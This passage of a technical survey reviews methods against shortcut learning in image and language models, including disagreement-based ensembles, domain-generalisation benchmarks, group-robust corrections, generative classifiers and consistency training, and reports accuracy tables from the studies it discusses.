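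Pagliardini and colleagues derive this from a worst case. Nobody knows the labels of the extra images, so $h_1$ could be wrong wherever another rule that fits the training data gives a different label. They therefore train the new model to fit the training data while disagreeing with $h_1$ as much as possible on the extra images.

They also prove that the search can find a new feature. Suppose colour and shape each take two values, both match the label in training, and $h_1$ uses colour. On an unlabelled image where colour and shape conflict, the new model can disagree with $h_1$ only by following shape. Where colour and shape match, the training labels already determine the answer. The new model therefore learns shape. The proof depends on unlabelled images that combine the features in ways the training set does not.

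The table shows test accuracy for the better of the two models. In the first three datasets, the shortcut predicts the training label perfectly. Camelyon17 is a tumour-detection dataset whose test images come from a new hospital.

| Dataset | ERM | D-BAT, unlabelled test images | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | – |
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
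| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | – |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

For the last column, the researchers paired digits with kinds of clothing or objects that were not part of the task, such as frogs, or used images from a different hospital. This still helped, but most of the gain disappeared for digits and vehicles.

Pagliardini and colleagues warn that a badly chosen unlabelled set can introduce a new shortcut. If the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the training images, the new model can use the same feature as $h_1$ and give the opposite answer on the unlabelled ones.

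### Independence instead of opposition

Even complete disagreement does not prove that two models use different features. A classifier and its exact opposite disagree on every image but respond to the same feature. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, therefore train for statistical independence. Their method, DivDis, puts several final layers, called heads, on one feature extractor and trains them all at once. Each head learns the training labels, and each pair pays a penalty equal to the mutual information between its predictions on the unlabelled images:

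$$L_{\text{MI}} = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}.$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the probability, averaged over the unlabelled images, that head $i$ predicts class $a$ and head $j$ predicts class $b$, and $p_i(a)$ and $p_j(b)$ are the corresponding probabilities for each head alone. The penalty is zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. A head could make the penalty zero by giving every unlabelled image the same label, so an optional term keeps the proportions of its predicted classes close to chosen values, such as the class proportions in the training set.

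The difference between the two penalties is clearest with two balanced classes. In the next table's example, each model assigns a probability of 90% to the class it predicts, and it predicts each class equally often.

| Unlabelled images on which the models agree | D-BAT penalty | DivDis penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.96 | 0 |
| 100% | 1.71 | 0.22 |

D-BAT rewards disagreement on every image, while DivDis rewards disagreement on half of them.

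Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds with no minority examples in the training set. DivDis trained two heads, used 16 labelled images from the test distribution to choose between them, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. Choosing between two separately trained networks in the same way gave 36.0%, so the gain came from the diversification, not the extra labels. The researchers' own implementation of the gradient penalty reached 33.4%. On MNIST-CIFAR, DivDis scored over 75%, compared with about 50% for ERM and group DRO.

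The advantage is less clear when minority examples are available. On the ordinary Waterbirds dataset, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 86.7% for JTT, a method that gives more weight to examples an earlier network misclassified. On CelebA, DivDis had 55.0% and JTT had 81.1%. These figures come from choosing the training settings by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels. When the settings were chosen by average accuracy, DivDis had the higher worst-group accuracy on both datasets, with 81.0% against 62.5% on Waterbirds and 55.0% against 40.6% on CelebA.

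### Each penalty suits different unlabelled data

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue that these results depend heavily on the choice of unlabelled data. They describe the data by its spurious ratio, the share of examples on which a model that uses the spurious feature gives the true label, and so agrees with the correct model. According to the table above, the correct model has the lowest D-BAT penalty when the ratio is 0 and the lowest DivDis penalty when it is 0.5.

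Benoit and colleagues prove this for points in a square with coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −1 and 1. The true rule assigns a point to class 1 if $x_1 > 0$, and the spurious rule does so if $x_2 < 0$. The training data cover only the top-left and bottom-right quarters, where the rules agree. Every classifier's decision boundary is a straight line through the centre, and the initial model has learned the spurious rule. To compare the penalties alone, they use a version of DivDis that trains one model after the other, as D-BAT does.

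| Spurious ratio of the unlabelled data | D-BAT's new rule | Sequential DivDis's new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The true rule | A diagonal line that uses both coordinates |
| 0.5 | The opposite of the spurious rule | The true rule |

At a ratio of 0, the unlabelled points lie in the other two quarters, where the rules always conflict. D-BAT disagrees with the spurious rule on every point and so learns the true rule, while DivDis disagrees on half of them and learns the diagonal. At 0.5, the points cover the whole square, and the true rule disagrees with the spurious one on exactly half of them, as DivDis requires. D-BAT still disagrees on every point, so it learns the reverse of the spurious rule. The reversed rule misclassifies all the training points, so D-BAT learns it only if the penalty is strong enough to outweigh the training loss.

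The same pattern appeared in networks trained on MNIST-CIFAR. D-BAT did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5. At other ratios, accuracy was up to 30 points lower, and changing the strength of the penalty or the number of models did not make up for the loss. As the ratio approached 1, the accuracy of both methods fell to chance, because the shortcut and the true rule then predict the same labels on the unlabelled images too.

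However, D-BAT can still work at a ratio of 0.5. Pagliardini and colleagues paired vehicles with random digits in their unlabelled test images, which gives that ratio, and D-BAT still reached 73.3%.

Developers rarely control the ratio, and they can't calculate it exactly without true labels. Unlabelled photographs from the same farms and deserts as the training set would have a ratio close to 1. Benoit and colleagues suggest either estimating the ratio and mixing the two penalties accordingly, or collecting unlabelled data with a particular ratio.

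### Why diversity alone is not enough

There are $2^n$ ways to label $n$ test images with two classes, and a sufficiently flexible network can fit the training set and still produce any of them. Benoit and colleagues prove that a collection of $2n - 1$ models can therefore be diverse without containing a good one. Every pair of models agrees on at most half of the test images, yet no model is more than 50% accurate.

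Four test images are enough to see how. Take seven models that get the following images right and the rest wrong:

- images 1 and 2
- images 3 and 4
- images 1 and 3
- images 2 and 4
- images 1 and 4
- images 2 and 3
- none

Two models agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. For example, the model that gets only images 1 and 2 right agrees with the model that gets only images 1 and 3 right on image 1, where both are right, and image 4, where both are wrong. No pair agrees on more than two images, and no model gets more than two right.

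The proposition shows that such collections exist, but not that training would find one. Networks learn some rules more readily than others, which makes a search with two models feasible. Benoit and colleagues found that the models from D-BAT and DivDis still reflect the inductive biases of their architecture and training procedure. The methods can therefore succeed only if a rule based on the core feature is among those the network learns relatively easily.

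That makes the choice of network important. On Waterbirds without minority examples and on Office-Home, a dataset of household objects in several visual styles, the best combination of architecture and pretraining beat the second best by 10 to 20 points. No combination was best on both datasets, and ImageNet accuracy predicted performance poorly. One vision transformer with the third-highest ImageNet accuracy failed completely with DivDis on both datasets. This sensitivity is unsurprising for Waterbirds, because pretraining alone can supply most of the features needed to recognise the birds.

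Training more models did not close the gap. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with two, three, four or five models. DivDis stayed between 48.4% and 51.7%, and its performance fell with as many as 64 heads. Larger collections of models had helped Teney and colleagues, but their images contained four separate predictive blocks, while Waterbirds has only one obvious predictive feature besides the core one. Benoit and colleagues did not test the gradient penalty.

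The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. To show this, Benoit and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and used the group as the true label. They also labelled the images in two other ways, one that a simple fully connected network (an MLP) learns easily and one that a ResNet-18 learns easily. The training set contained only images on which all three labellings agree, so each network started with the labelling it learns easily as its shortcut. In the unlabelled set, one shortcut was always wrong and the other was right half the time. The table shows D-BAT's test accuracy.

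| Shortcut that is always wrong in the unlabelled data | MLP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The ResNet's | 55.4% | 77.0% |

With the same training data, changing the unlabelled images reversed which architecture worked. D-BAT succeeds when the network's own shortcut has a ratio of 0 in those images, and does little better than chance when the ratio is 0.5. A developer therefore needs to know which shortcut the network will learn before choosing the unlabelled data.

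### Replacing the collected images

An image generator might supply suitable unlabelled images when they are hard to collect. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) train a diffusion model on the same correlated images as the classifiers. The generated images are used only to make the classifiers disagree, so they need no labels, unlike the generated backgrounds used as ordinary training data.

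The method works because a partly trained diffusion model can produce combinations of features that were missing from its training data, such as a heart in a colour that no heart had in training. Very early in training, many of its pictures show new combinations but look unrealistic. The useful stage falls between this and a later one, when the pictures look realistic but mostly repeat combinations from the training data.

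The researchers trained ensembles of 100 ResNet-18 networks with five kinds of disagreement penalty, using either 3,000 generated pictures or real images without the correlation. They then tested which cue each network followed most. Without a penalty, every network followed the shortcut. The next table shows the result for the penalty that moved the most networks away from the shortcut. The networks' average accuracy on data like the training set is in brackets.

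| Dataset | Shortcut | Still using the shortcut, real images | Still using the shortcut, generated images | Accuracy without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | Colour | 84% (72.9%) | 89% (78.6%) | 100% |
| UTKFace | Ethnicity | 62% (84.7%) | 77% (81.6%) | 92.0% |
| CelebA | Pale skin | 86% (72.4%) | 91% (65.0%) | 85.7% |

Generated pictures made the predictions almost as diverse as real ones did, but most networks still used the shortcut in both cases. The paper's claim that the method is enough to remove dependence on shortcuts is therefore too strong. At best, the method produces a minority of networks that use other features, and it lowers average accuracy considerably. Scimeca and colleagues also used some real uncorrelated images to set the strength of the penalties, so the method did not avoid such images entirely.

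*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) instead applies D-BAT's penalty to the ImageNet training images themselves, giving more weight to those that are hard for the ensemble. To save computation, the method compares one random pair of models at a time and trains only the last two layers. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an earlier network misclassified, the average of five models scored 43.0%, compared with 37.9% for a single model. With 50 models, the score rose to 50.6%. Five-model averages trained with D-BAT and DivDis scored 37.8% and 36.3% on the same photographs, no better than the single model, although both beat it by almost two points on artificially corrupted images.

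This result does not show that the models avoided a particular shortcut. If a shortcut matches the label in every training image, a model that uses the shortcut and a model that uses the core feature give the same answers on all the images, including the hard ones. Penalising agreement on those images therefore can't favour the core feature.

*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains several heads to classify clean images correctly and to disagree on blurred copies, which make up about 30% of each batch. This method would have a similar problem if someone used it against shortcuts, because blurring an image of a waterbird on a lake keeps the bird and the lake together, so the spurious ratio stays the same. But the method is meant to detect unfamiliar images, and disagreement can help with that even when every head relies on the same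 features.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* presents a method that doesn't use disagreement. After training a network, the method identifies the three most important input directions in each layer's weights and prevents the next network from using them. It repeats this over many rounds, blocking more directions each time. On MNIST-CIFAR, swapping the photographs for those of the other class didn't affect the early networks, but it made networks from later rounds misclassify more than 70% of images.

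The method did not work on larger image networks, probably because a network can store the same feature in a different direction. When researchers refitted a linear classifier to the features of ten networks on a related task, accuracy was 30.4% with blocking and 29.8% without it. Penalising similarity between the networks' internal features, regardless of direction, did better than ordinary ensembles on images, but no version of the method did so on language models.

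*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) applies diversification after deployment, adapting several versions of a model to incoming test data while keeping them different. Of the strategies it compares, a gradient-based one had the highest average accuracy on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and two datasets with changes in style.

### Choosing among the models

All the models in a successful collection fit the training data, so accuracy on an ordinary validation set doesn't show which one is best. Teney and colleagues point out that the photographs of people climbing and diving could equally well be used to train a model to recognise places. The images and labels alone therefore don't show that the background is the wrong cue.

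For this reason, they use oracle selection, reporting whichever model does best on the test data, and Benoit and colleagues do the same. To check that the selected model had not just done well by chance, Teney and colleagues took the model that was best on art paintings and tested it on a separate collection of photographs. It had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the best model trained without the penalty. Pagliardini and colleagues choose between their two models by validation accuracy. This can reveal a perfect shortcut only if the correlation does not always hold in the validation images.

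DivDis also has a rule that needs fewer labels. It selects the unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most, 16 by default, has them labelled, and keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. On MNIST-CIFAR, one label was enough. Labelling random images also works but can take more labels. If two heads disagree on half the images, five random labels have a 97% chance of including a disputed image, but if they disagree on only 5%, it takes 59 labels to reach a 95% chance.

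A person can sometimes choose between the heads without any new labels. Heat maps of a single training image from MNIST-CIFAR showed that one head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle. Anyone who knows the task is to recognise vehicles can use these heat maps to pick the right head.

A developer with a few labelled examples could also use them for last-layer retraining. On the versions of Waterbirds and CelebA without minority examples, DivDis with four labels outperformed last-layer retraining with 128. Choosing between two trained heads takes far less information than fitting a new layer. DivDis also had some advantage in this comparison because it trained on unlabelled images from the test distribution.

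Instead of keeping one head, a developer can reweight all of them. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, give head $k$ the weight

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}},$$

where $L_k$ is its total error on a few labelled examples from the new setting. A head that gets all five examples right receives about 55 times the weight of one that gets four wrong. The main application is to reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. People disagree about this, so several heads can be right for different users, and an equal average blurs them together.

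In one test, weighting the heads equally predicted preferences about harmlessness with 50.9% accuracy. Reweighting them raised this to 57.7%, while fine-tuning a model on that task gave 73.3%. Reweighting can only produce rules that combine the existing heads, and it helped less when the inputs had changed severely.

The labels used for the final choice are therefore only part of the outside information diversification needs. The unlabelled images determine which features the models can separate, and the penalty depends on an assumption about how often the shortcut holds in those images. The architecture and pretraining determine which alternatives the search is likely to find. A few labels may be enough to choose a good model if the shortcut is right in about half of the unlabelled images and the network can learn the core feature. If the unlabelled images repeat the training correlation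 and none of the models learns the core feature, more labels for choosing among them won't help.

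## Does diversity improve accuracy under naturally occurring shifts?

Many of the largest gains so far come from datasets with a planted shortcut, such as coloured digits or birds pasted onto backgrounds. When a model is applied to data from a new hospital or a later year, usually nobody knows which correlations have changed, if any. Researchers in domain generalisation study this by training models on data from several sources, called domains, and testing them on another.

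By 2020 the field had produced more than thirty specialised methods, but papers tested them on different datasets with different networks, and some did not explain how they chose their training settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to compare such methods under the same conditions.

### DomainBed

The first version of DomainBed compared ERM with eight other methods on seven image datasets, using each domain in turn for testing. The researchers tried 20 random draws of training settings for each method and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The methods could use the domain of each training example but had no labels for spurious features, so Group DRO gave more weight to difficult domains rather than to groups defined by label and spurious feature.

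The table shows average accuracy on the missing domains under three ways of choosing the settings. IRM is the penalty from *Invariant Risk Minimization*.

| Data used to choose settings | ERM, all datasets | Best other method, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
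| Labelled images from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point. ERM also beat the best published averages on four of the datasets, with 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home, for example. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that ERM's results improved because they used a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning. Some of the gains in earlier papers may therefore have come from comparisons with a weak version of ERM.

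Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the relation between image and label changes between domains. IRM beat ERM there by 11.7 points, but only when settings were chosen using labelled test images. With settings chosen the same way, IRM averaged 1.8 points below ERM on the other six datasets. Those six mainly test diversity shift, so the tie between ERM and its rivals is weak evidence about how they compare when a correlation learned in training fails at test time.

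### Later benchmarks

Stronger baselines have continued to shrink or erase apparent gains over ERM. *ERM++* (2023) reports that ERM, with further tuning, outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) repeated some published experiments on Terra Incognita, the camera-trap dataset. The published accuracies were 56.4% for a method called IB-ERM and 46.1% for ERM, a gap of 10.3 points. In the new runs they were 50.3% and 49.0%, a gap of 1.3 points.

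Weight averaging has done somewhat better, with DiWA beating ERM by up to 2.4 points on five of DomainBed's datasets.

Benchmarks test different shifts, so a method can succeed on one and fail on another. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that Waterbirds and CelebA contain spurious correlations but no new test domain. The test images in FMoW, a collection of satellite images, come from later years than the training images, but they don't reverse the correlations in the training data. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one spurious-correlation benchmark often did poorly on others. They advise developers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

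Specialised methods can improve on ERM more when clinical data contains planted spurious correlations. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), they beat ERM significantly only when the planted correlation was extreme and reversed at test time. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained on data without it.

The older benchmarks may be too easy for models trained on web data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the domains within standard benchmarks are not well separated, and suggests that CLIP's training data may already include images similar to those in the benchmarks.

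### Accuracy on the line

If better ordinary accuracy always brought better accuracy under a shift, developers could choose models without any data from the new distribution. Miller and colleagues found a pattern close to this across many image models, as Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) recount in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. When each model is a point on a graph of in-distribution against OOD accuracy, the points lie near a rising line:

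$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b.$$

The probit function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy to the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy would have 78% accuracy under the shift, and one with 95% would have 87%.

Mania and Sra attribute the pattern to mild shifts and to models making similar mistakes. They argue that a weaker model rarely classifies an example correctly when a stronger model gets it wrong. Diversification methods try to create such cases.

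The linear relationship between ordinary and OOD accuracy does not hold everywhere. A large study by Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on many datasets. On some pairs of domains, models with almost the same ordinary accuracy differed widely in OOD accuracy, while on others every model did badly under the shift. The study found no pair on which OOD accuracy tended to fall as ordinary accuracy rose.

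### When the two accuracies trade off

It is easy to construct a dataset where OOD accuracy falls as ordinary accuracy rises. For example, if a background indicates one class in training and another in the OOD test data, models that rely more on the background have higher ordinary accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues looked for the same effect in Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset whose test images come from a new hospital.

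They took ten networks pretrained with different seeds, froze their features and refitted the final layer. Refitting each network with ten new seeds, for between one and ten epochs, gave 1,000 ERM classifiers. They trained another 24,000 with the gradient-alignment penalty from *Evading the Simplicity Bias*. Neither kind of training used labels from the new hospital.

For nearly every pretrained network, longer ERM training slightly raised accuracy on the original hospitals but lowered it on the new one. The penalised classifiers covered a wider range and made the pattern clearer. As accuracy on the original hospitals increased, accuracy on the new one rose up to a point, then fell.

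Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this because they compared too narrow a selection of models. When they plotted only the ERM classifiers trained for ten epochs and pooled all the pretrained networks, the downward-sloping lines disappeared.

They also found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets, this time without the diversity penalty. One dataset involved sorting research abstracts into 172 subjects, with test abstracts from a different period. Another was Waterbirds, where the trade-off was between ordinary and worst-group accuracy. The pattern therefore occurs under natural shifts as well as planted ones.

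Wrong labels can also reverse the relationship between ordinary and OOD accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the two rose together on Colored MNIST when few labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when more were. The same happened on a modified version of FMoW. Stopping training before the network fitted the wrong labels kept the relationship positive, which agrees with the theory that memorising wrong labels reduces the core feature's advantage.

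### Choosing a model without data from the new setting

Validation accuracy on in-distribution data is a good guide for choosing a model only when accuracy under shift rises with it, and in-distribution data can't show whether it does. Teney and colleagues conclude that studies which select models by in-distribution accuracy will miss the models that do best under shift whenever there is a trade-off between the two accuracies.

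A developer with data from several hospitals can imitate the shift by holding out one hospital for validation. On DomainBed, this method did worse than ordinary validation, giving ERM an average accuracy of 63.8% instead of 67.0%. Most of the difference came from Colored MNIST; on the other six datasets it was only 0.8 points. The method works if the new hospital differs from the old ones in the same way they differ from one another. It fails on Colored MNIST because only the test environment reverses the link between colour and label.

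The experiments on Camelyon17 show that diversification can produce classifiers that do better in a new hospital, but a developer needs labels from that hospital to identify them. The developer could use the same labels to compare earlier checkpoints of a single model.

### Do ensembles gain from diversity or from size?

An ensemble can improve OOD accuracy just by improving ordinary accuracy, without using any new kind of feature. On the example line above, raising ordinary accuracy from 90% to 92% would raise OOD accuracy from 78% to about 82%. A single larger model with 92% ordinary accuracy should also reach about 82%. An ensemble is therefore evidence that diversity adds robustness only if its OOD accuracy is higher than that of a single model with the same ordinary accuracy.

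Some experiments suggest that size is not the whole explanation. Zhang and Bottou's joined features outperformed a single network of similar total size, and Hidayat's eight small networks far outperformed a larger one. But Hidayat's larger network did worse than even one of the small ones, so it was a poor baseline for the ensemble. The result also came from planted backgrounds and may not hold under natural shifts.

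Training networks to disagree can also reduce accuracy, as it did in Scimeca and colleagues' experiments with generated pictures. Unless someone selects the useful networks, the average also includes the others.

### Comparison with group-based methods

A fair comparison must also give every method the same labels for training and for choosing settings. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compare methods without group labels at either stage and choose settings by accuracy on the worst class.

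The table gives their worst-group accuracies. Diverse Prototypical Ensembles represents each class with several prototypes. MARLA, the paper's own method, starts from a network trained by ERM and finds the directions in its features along which poorly classified examples vary most. It then corrects the network's output only along those directions.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
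|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 51.0% | 65.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.0% | 73.7% | 64.4% | 63.8% |
| Diverse Prototypical Ensembles | 91.0% | 81.9% | 69.9% | 69.3% |
| MARLA | 90.1% | 82.8% | 71.6% | 69.7% |

The diverse ensemble clearly beats ERM, JTT and last-layer retraining on most of these datasets, but a correction to a single network does about as well. Gains of this size therefore do not require several models that use different features. The comparison is not exact, because the ensemble's figures come from its own paper, while Gourabathina and colleagues ran the other methods themselves. The ensemble also had lower average accuracy on CelebA than MARLA (89.8% compared with 95.2%).

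Using group labels only to choose settings can affect results more than the choice of method does. JTT's published results, which used labels this way, are 15.5 points higher on Waterbirds and 32.8 points higher on CelebA than its results in the table, though some of the difference may come from the new implementation.

All four datasets in the table involve a change in how common each group is, not a new domain. Gourabathina and colleagues also used hospital data in which some combinations of age, sex or race are naturally rare. On GRACE, an international registry of heart patients, ERM already reached 93.3% on its worst group. MARLA reached 94.2%, a difference within the variation between runs, while JTT reached only 67.2%. Gourabathina and colleagues did not test the diverse ensemble on these data.

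### Correcting a biased network with little data

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested five correction methods under harsher conditions. Most datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, with only eight training images in each minority group. All methods started from the same ResNet-18, which had no pretraining and had learned the shortcut.

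P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both find the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the shortcut. P-ClArC removes this direction, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it. Both methods need group labels, as do last-layer retraining and group DRO.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) instead creates new training images. A diffusion model changes each image just enough to flip the network's prediction. If a teacher judges that the true class has not changed, the new image joins the training set with the original label. CFKD therefore diversifies the training data where the network makes mistakes. It needs no group labels, but its teacher in this study was a network trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked.

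The next table shows worst-group accuracy with correct group labels. Follicles contains microscope images of ovarian follicles, whose size naturally correlates with their stage of growth. In the other datasets, Delzer and Bender resampled the images to strengthen a correlation with the hospital's colour cast or the person's gender. "Both" means they did this in both classes, and "one" means they did it in only one.

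| Dataset | Before | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Camelyon17, both | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Camelyon17, one | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 65.3% | 54.9% | 36.2% |
| CelebA, both | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| CelebA, one | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 55.8% | 66.1% | 67.9% |

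No method was best in every test. CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the study's nine tests, but it lowered worst-group accuracy in one version of Camelyon17. On Follicles, the only dataset with an unaltered natural correlation, all five methods helped by similar amounts. Its test set has only about 150 images, so the small differences between methods mean little.

Last-layer retraining did much worse on CelebA than in its original tests. The retraining reused training images, which the network already classified correctly, so little error was left to learn from. Choosing settings was also unreliable because each minority group had only two validation images.

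In practice, the labels would also be worse. An automatic tool that groups images by which pixels influence the network gave no usable group labels in four of the nine tests. The study compares targeted new data with other corrections, but it does not test diversity between models because it included no ensemble or diversification method.

### Generative classifiers

Another way to make a model learn more than the shortcut is to change what it has to predict. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an input, $p(y \mid x)$. A generative classifier learns how likely the input is under each label, $p(x \mid y)$, and chooses

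$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y\; p(x \mid y)\,p(y).$$

A network can fit the labels using only the background, but it can't model a whole photograph that way. Training it to model the photograph therefore encourages it to learn both the bird and the background. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) used diffusion models for images and an autoregressive language model, which predicts text one token at a time, for comments.

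All models were trained from scratch. No group labels were used, and settings were chosen by in-distribution accuracy balanced across classes. The table shows accuracy under each dataset's shift.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | CivilComments, worst group | Camelyon17, new hospital | FMoW, worst region in later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 32.2% | 50.5% | 53.3% | 78.3% | 27.5% |
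| JTT | 32.9% | 42.1% | 55.6% | 65.8% | 31.8% |
| Class-balanced retraining | 31.6% | 68.9% | 58.1% | 78.3% | 26.1% |
| Generative classifier | 79.4% | 69.4% | 61.4% | 90.8% | 35.8% |

The generative classifier did best on all five datasets, including the two with naturally new domains. Part of its advantage comes from better accuracy overall. On Waterbirds and FMoW, it follows the same trend as ordinary classifiers, with OOD accuracy about as high as its better in-distribution accuracy would predict. On CelebA and CivilComments, its OOD accuracy is higher than that trend predicts. Its in-distribution accuracy on CivilComments was only 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for ERM.

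Size does not seem to explain the gains. The image generator had 395 million parameters and the ResNet-50 had 26 million, but larger ResNets did not improve worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, the generative model was smaller than the classifier. Li and colleagues also found that the ordinary classifier's gradients on majority examples faded quickly during training while the generative model's did not, which fits the account of gradient starvation.

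The approach can do worse than ordinary training. In a simple Gaussian example, a linear generative classifier ignored the spurious feature when the core feature had little noise. When the core feature's standard deviation was four times as large, the classifier did worse than logistic regression both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. Diffusion classifiers are also slow because they process each image many times for every possible class.

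Li and colleagues did not compare their method with diversification. On Camelyon17, their method reached 90.8% accuracy, while D-BAT reached 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital and 88.8% with unlabelled images from another hospital. The studies used different networks, but these results suggest that diversification has no clear advantage on this dataset unless unlabelled images from the test hospital are available.

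### Consistency training in language models

Consistency training teaches a language model to give similar answers across different samples or versions of a prompt, usually with its own answers as labels. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tests whether this reduces several unwanted behaviours, including reliance on a planted shortcut in restaurant reviews. In the training data, reviews that mentioned "ambiance" tended to have sentiment scores of 3 or 4, and the test data reversed this relation.

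The researchers first fine-tuned open models on the biased reviews, then applied consistency training. Five of the methods create new labels without human help. One generates several answers and keeps the one the model is most confident in, and another keeps answers that agree across different formats. Overall, these methods reduced the unwanted behaviour in half of 173 runs, so they had no systematic effect. This is plausible because a model that follows the shortcut in every version of its answer is already consistent.

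Two other methods pair a prompt that contains a misleading cue with one that does not. Training the model to give the same answer to both reduced the unwanted behaviour by 13.2 percentage points on average, with improvement in 14 of 20 runs. Matching the model's internal activations across the two prompts increased it by 9.5 points, with improvement in 6 of 20 runs. Neither result was statistically significant. Both methods require someone to identify the cue first, since the two prompts in each pair must differ in it.
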